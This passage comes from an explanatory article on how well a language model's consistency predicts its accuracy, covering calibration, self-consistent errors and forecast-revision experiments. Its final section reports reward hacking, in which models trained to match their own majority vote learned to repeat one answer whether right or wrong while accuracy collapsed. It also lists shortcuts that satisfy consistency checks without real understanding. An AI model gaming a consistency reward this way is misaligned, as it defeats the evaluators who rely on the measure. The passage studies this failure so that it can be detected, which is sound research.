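Later studies found similar patterns with other tests. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's belief at the start of its reasoning with its belief at the end. The score is the slope of the change in belief on the starting belief. It should be 0, because a rational reasoner can't predict which way new evidence will move its belief. If beliefs that start at 0.7 end at 0.8 on average, and those that start at 0.3 end at 0.2, the score is 0.5. A positive score means that reasoning tends to entrench the starting belief. The paper found such entrenchment across models, and more of it went with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. A high score is not always a fault, though, because moving a model's first guesses away from 0.5 is an improvement if they were too close to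 it.

In October 2026, Potash published consistency and accuracy results for seven current models. Across these models, average inconsistency and average error have a rank correlation of about 0.85, although seven is again a very small sample.

### Finding one model's unreliable answers

Potash's data also cover the case of someone who has already chosen a model and needs to know which of its answers to distrust. In one type of problem, a model reads reports from news sources and each source's track record, then estimates the probability of a claim directly. In separate conversations, it estimates the probability that a source is careful, and the claim's probability if the source is careful and if it is careless. Combining these gives a second estimate of the claim's probability.

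Within each model, the direct estimate tended to have a larger error when the gap between the two estimates was larger. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log odds, the direct estimate's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

Part of this correlation is automatic, as Potash notes, because the direct estimate appears in both the gap and the error. If the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37, and the result for Haiku is barely higher. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of any deeper link between coherence and knowledge, though the gap can still be useful as a warning.

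A user also can't tell from a warning which estimate to keep. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two estimates were far apart, the composed one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. But for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the composed estimate had the larger average error. A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The direct estimates that nearly matched their composed counterparts were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 in log odds, which is 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

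### The same wrong answer every time

Many users rely on a simpler check, which is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if it doesn't change. This measures repeatability rather than internal consistency, but it is often informative. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and found that agreement among samples gave better-calibrated confidence than existing methods of correcting a model's confidence afterwards.

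Consistency doesn't predict accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original answer. In one example, a model always names aluminum as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. The next table gives their counts for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The last column is calculated from those counts.

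| Model | Errors repeated every time | Other errors | Share of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
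| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The largest models make far fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors are repeated every time. The counts don't show how often a repeated answer is wrong, since that also depends on how many correct answers are repeated.

Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting errors. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method based on variation among samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which have no variation to detect. Methods that don't rely on variation, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, also did worse on these errors.

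A second model helps because models seldom share these errors. Of 4,638 self-consistent errors that Qwen 2.5 7B made on TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 70B repeated 5% and the larger Qwen models repeated about 14%. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a classifier on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the original classifier. Scores on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. However, training the classifiers still requires questions with known answers.

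Internal consistency checks can catch some repeated errors because they use different questions, but they miss errors where one false belief affects every answer, as in the earlier First Lady example. Paleka and colleagues point out that Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and agreement across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Scores that look like consistency

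Some studies report a score for agreement with Bayes' rule, which readers could mistake for a check of internal consistency or external accuracy. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The assistant can't see the user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, but it sees which flight the user chose in each earlier round.

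The researchers distinguish two scores. Oracle accuracy is how often the model's recommendation matches the user's true choice. Bayes accuracy is how often it matches the recommendation of an ideal Bayesian assistant with the same evidence. Even the ideal assistant sometimes misses the user's true choice, because a few rounds do not fully reveal the user's preferences. A model can match the ideal assistant but miss the user's choice, or the reverse.

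One fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, and another learned from users' true choices. Bayes accuracy was 0.84 for the first and 0.69 for the second, with 0.33 expected by chance. Bayes accuracy is still an external score because the reference comes from outside the model.

Two further tests were closer to internal checks. The order of the earlier rounds should not matter, and shuffling them made no significant difference to either model's Bayes accuracy. Both models passed that test despite the gap of 0.15 between them. (The test compares averages, so individual recommendations could still have changed.)

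The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its activations and calculated the best recommendation given those beliefs. These recommendations had a Bayes accuracy of 0.86 for the model trained on the ideal assistant, close to its actual accuracy of 0.84, and 0.78 for the other model, well above its actual accuracy of 0.69. The second model therefore made poorer use of the information it had, which its Bayes accuracy alone would not have shown.

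Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared a model's probabilities with its own outputs and with an outside standard. GPT-4o mini rated 96,800 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment on a scale from 1 to 4 stars. In one version, the model stated the percentage chance that an article belonged in each category. In another, the researchers took the token probabilities for the four scores.

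Unlike the stated percentages, the token probabilities closely matched the scores the model gave when asked again. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same figures of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for one to four stars. For articles with those figures, the model actually gave three stars more than 90% of the time.

That mismatch isn't necessarily an inconsistency. As with Wagner and Abend's coin, the best single guess is always the most likely outcome, which here is three stars. The more telling problem is that the percentages hardly varied between articles, so they contained little information about any particular article.

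The assessors had destroyed the scores for individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang used each department's average score as a proxy. Scores weighted by token probability correlated slightly better with this average than scores from the usual prompt did, while scores weighted by the stated percentages correlated substantially worse. The method that better predicted the model's own outputs was therefore also better by this outside standard, but this compares only two methods on one model.

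### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Their program generated linked questions, collected the model's forecasts and replaced them with the consistent prices that an arbitrageur would choose. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

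Even the targeted check can fail after one adjustment, though repeating the adjustment helped. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for its paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Adjusting each of the first two estimates against the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which are as far apart as before.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example of how adjusting forecasts to make them consistent can make one of them less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest change that fixes this makes both forecasts 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it less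 accurate.

The total squared error still falls in that case, from 0.040 to 0.025. This is guaranteed for rules about sums and orderings, because the true probabilities obey the same rules, and moving the estimates to the nearest values that obey them can't increase the total squared error. The improvement can be tiny, though, and may be on unimportant questions. The guarantee also doesn't cover rules about products, such as the one for the PNS, because averaging two consistent sets of estimates can produce an inconsistent one. For example, 0, 0 and 0 satisfy *a* × *b* = *c*, as do 1, 1 and 1, but their averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 do not.

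Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of revising forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. Their own method fine-tunes a smaller Qwen model, which takes as input the forecasts for a set of linked questions and GPT-5.1's reasoning. The training rewards accuracy on resolved questions, consistency, and closeness to the original forecasts roughly equally. The test covered 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026.

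| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in sum violations | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| The same without the consistency reward | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| The same without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
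| GPT-5.1 told to make forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than the fine-tuned model, and one was also less accurate than the original forecasts. Dropping the consistency reward left many more violations but made no detectable difference to accuracy on these questions (*p* = 0.70).

The consistency reward may have improved accuracy on the linked questions. A consistent forecaster has the same Brier score for a question and its negation, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. The fine-tuned model reduced these to 0.138 and 0.141. The comparison without the consistency reward covers accuracy only on the original questions, so it can't show how much of the larger improvement on the negations came from that reward.

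### When consistency becomes the target

Any correlation between consistency and accuracy in ordinary models may weaken once developers train for consistency. This is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less informative when people optimize for it. Ordinary models are probably consistent partly because they understand the subject, which also makes them accurate. But training rewards consistency however the model achieves it, and some ways are easier than understanding the subject. Answering 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks above. A forecaster could pass all ten by imagining one future in detail and giving every event in it a probability of 1 and every other event 0. If half of its answers were right, its Brier score would be 0.5, twice as bad as always answering 50%.

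A model that gets the linked questions in one conversation can also make its answers coherent by adjusting the later ones to fit the earlier ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence within one conversation as a weaker test than coherence across separate ones.

Paleka and colleagues warn that training could exploit their measures in this way. No published study appears to have trained a model on internal consistency alone and then tested whether its consistency still predicted its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues come closest, but they also rewarded accuracy and closeness to the original forecasts, and both rewards discourage such shortcuts. They also did not measure the correlation between consistency and accuracy before and after training.

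There is direct evidence that repeatability can stop predicting accuracy when a model is trained for it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned rewards for giving the answer that most of its own samples gave. Accuracy rose at first, but later the reward jumped suddenly and accuracy on held-out tests collapsed, because the model had learned to give the same answer whether or not it was right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case with Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on competition mathematics with majority votes as the target. Agreement among its samples soon reached its maximum, and accuracy then leveled off. Once nearly all samples agree on every question, agreement can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

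Developers who train for internal consistency can guard against this by keeping some consistency checks out of training. In the adjustment experiment, such checks would have shown that the gains were narrow. They would not detect a forecaster whose estimates all fit the same imaginary future, so the evaluator also needs some questions with known answers.
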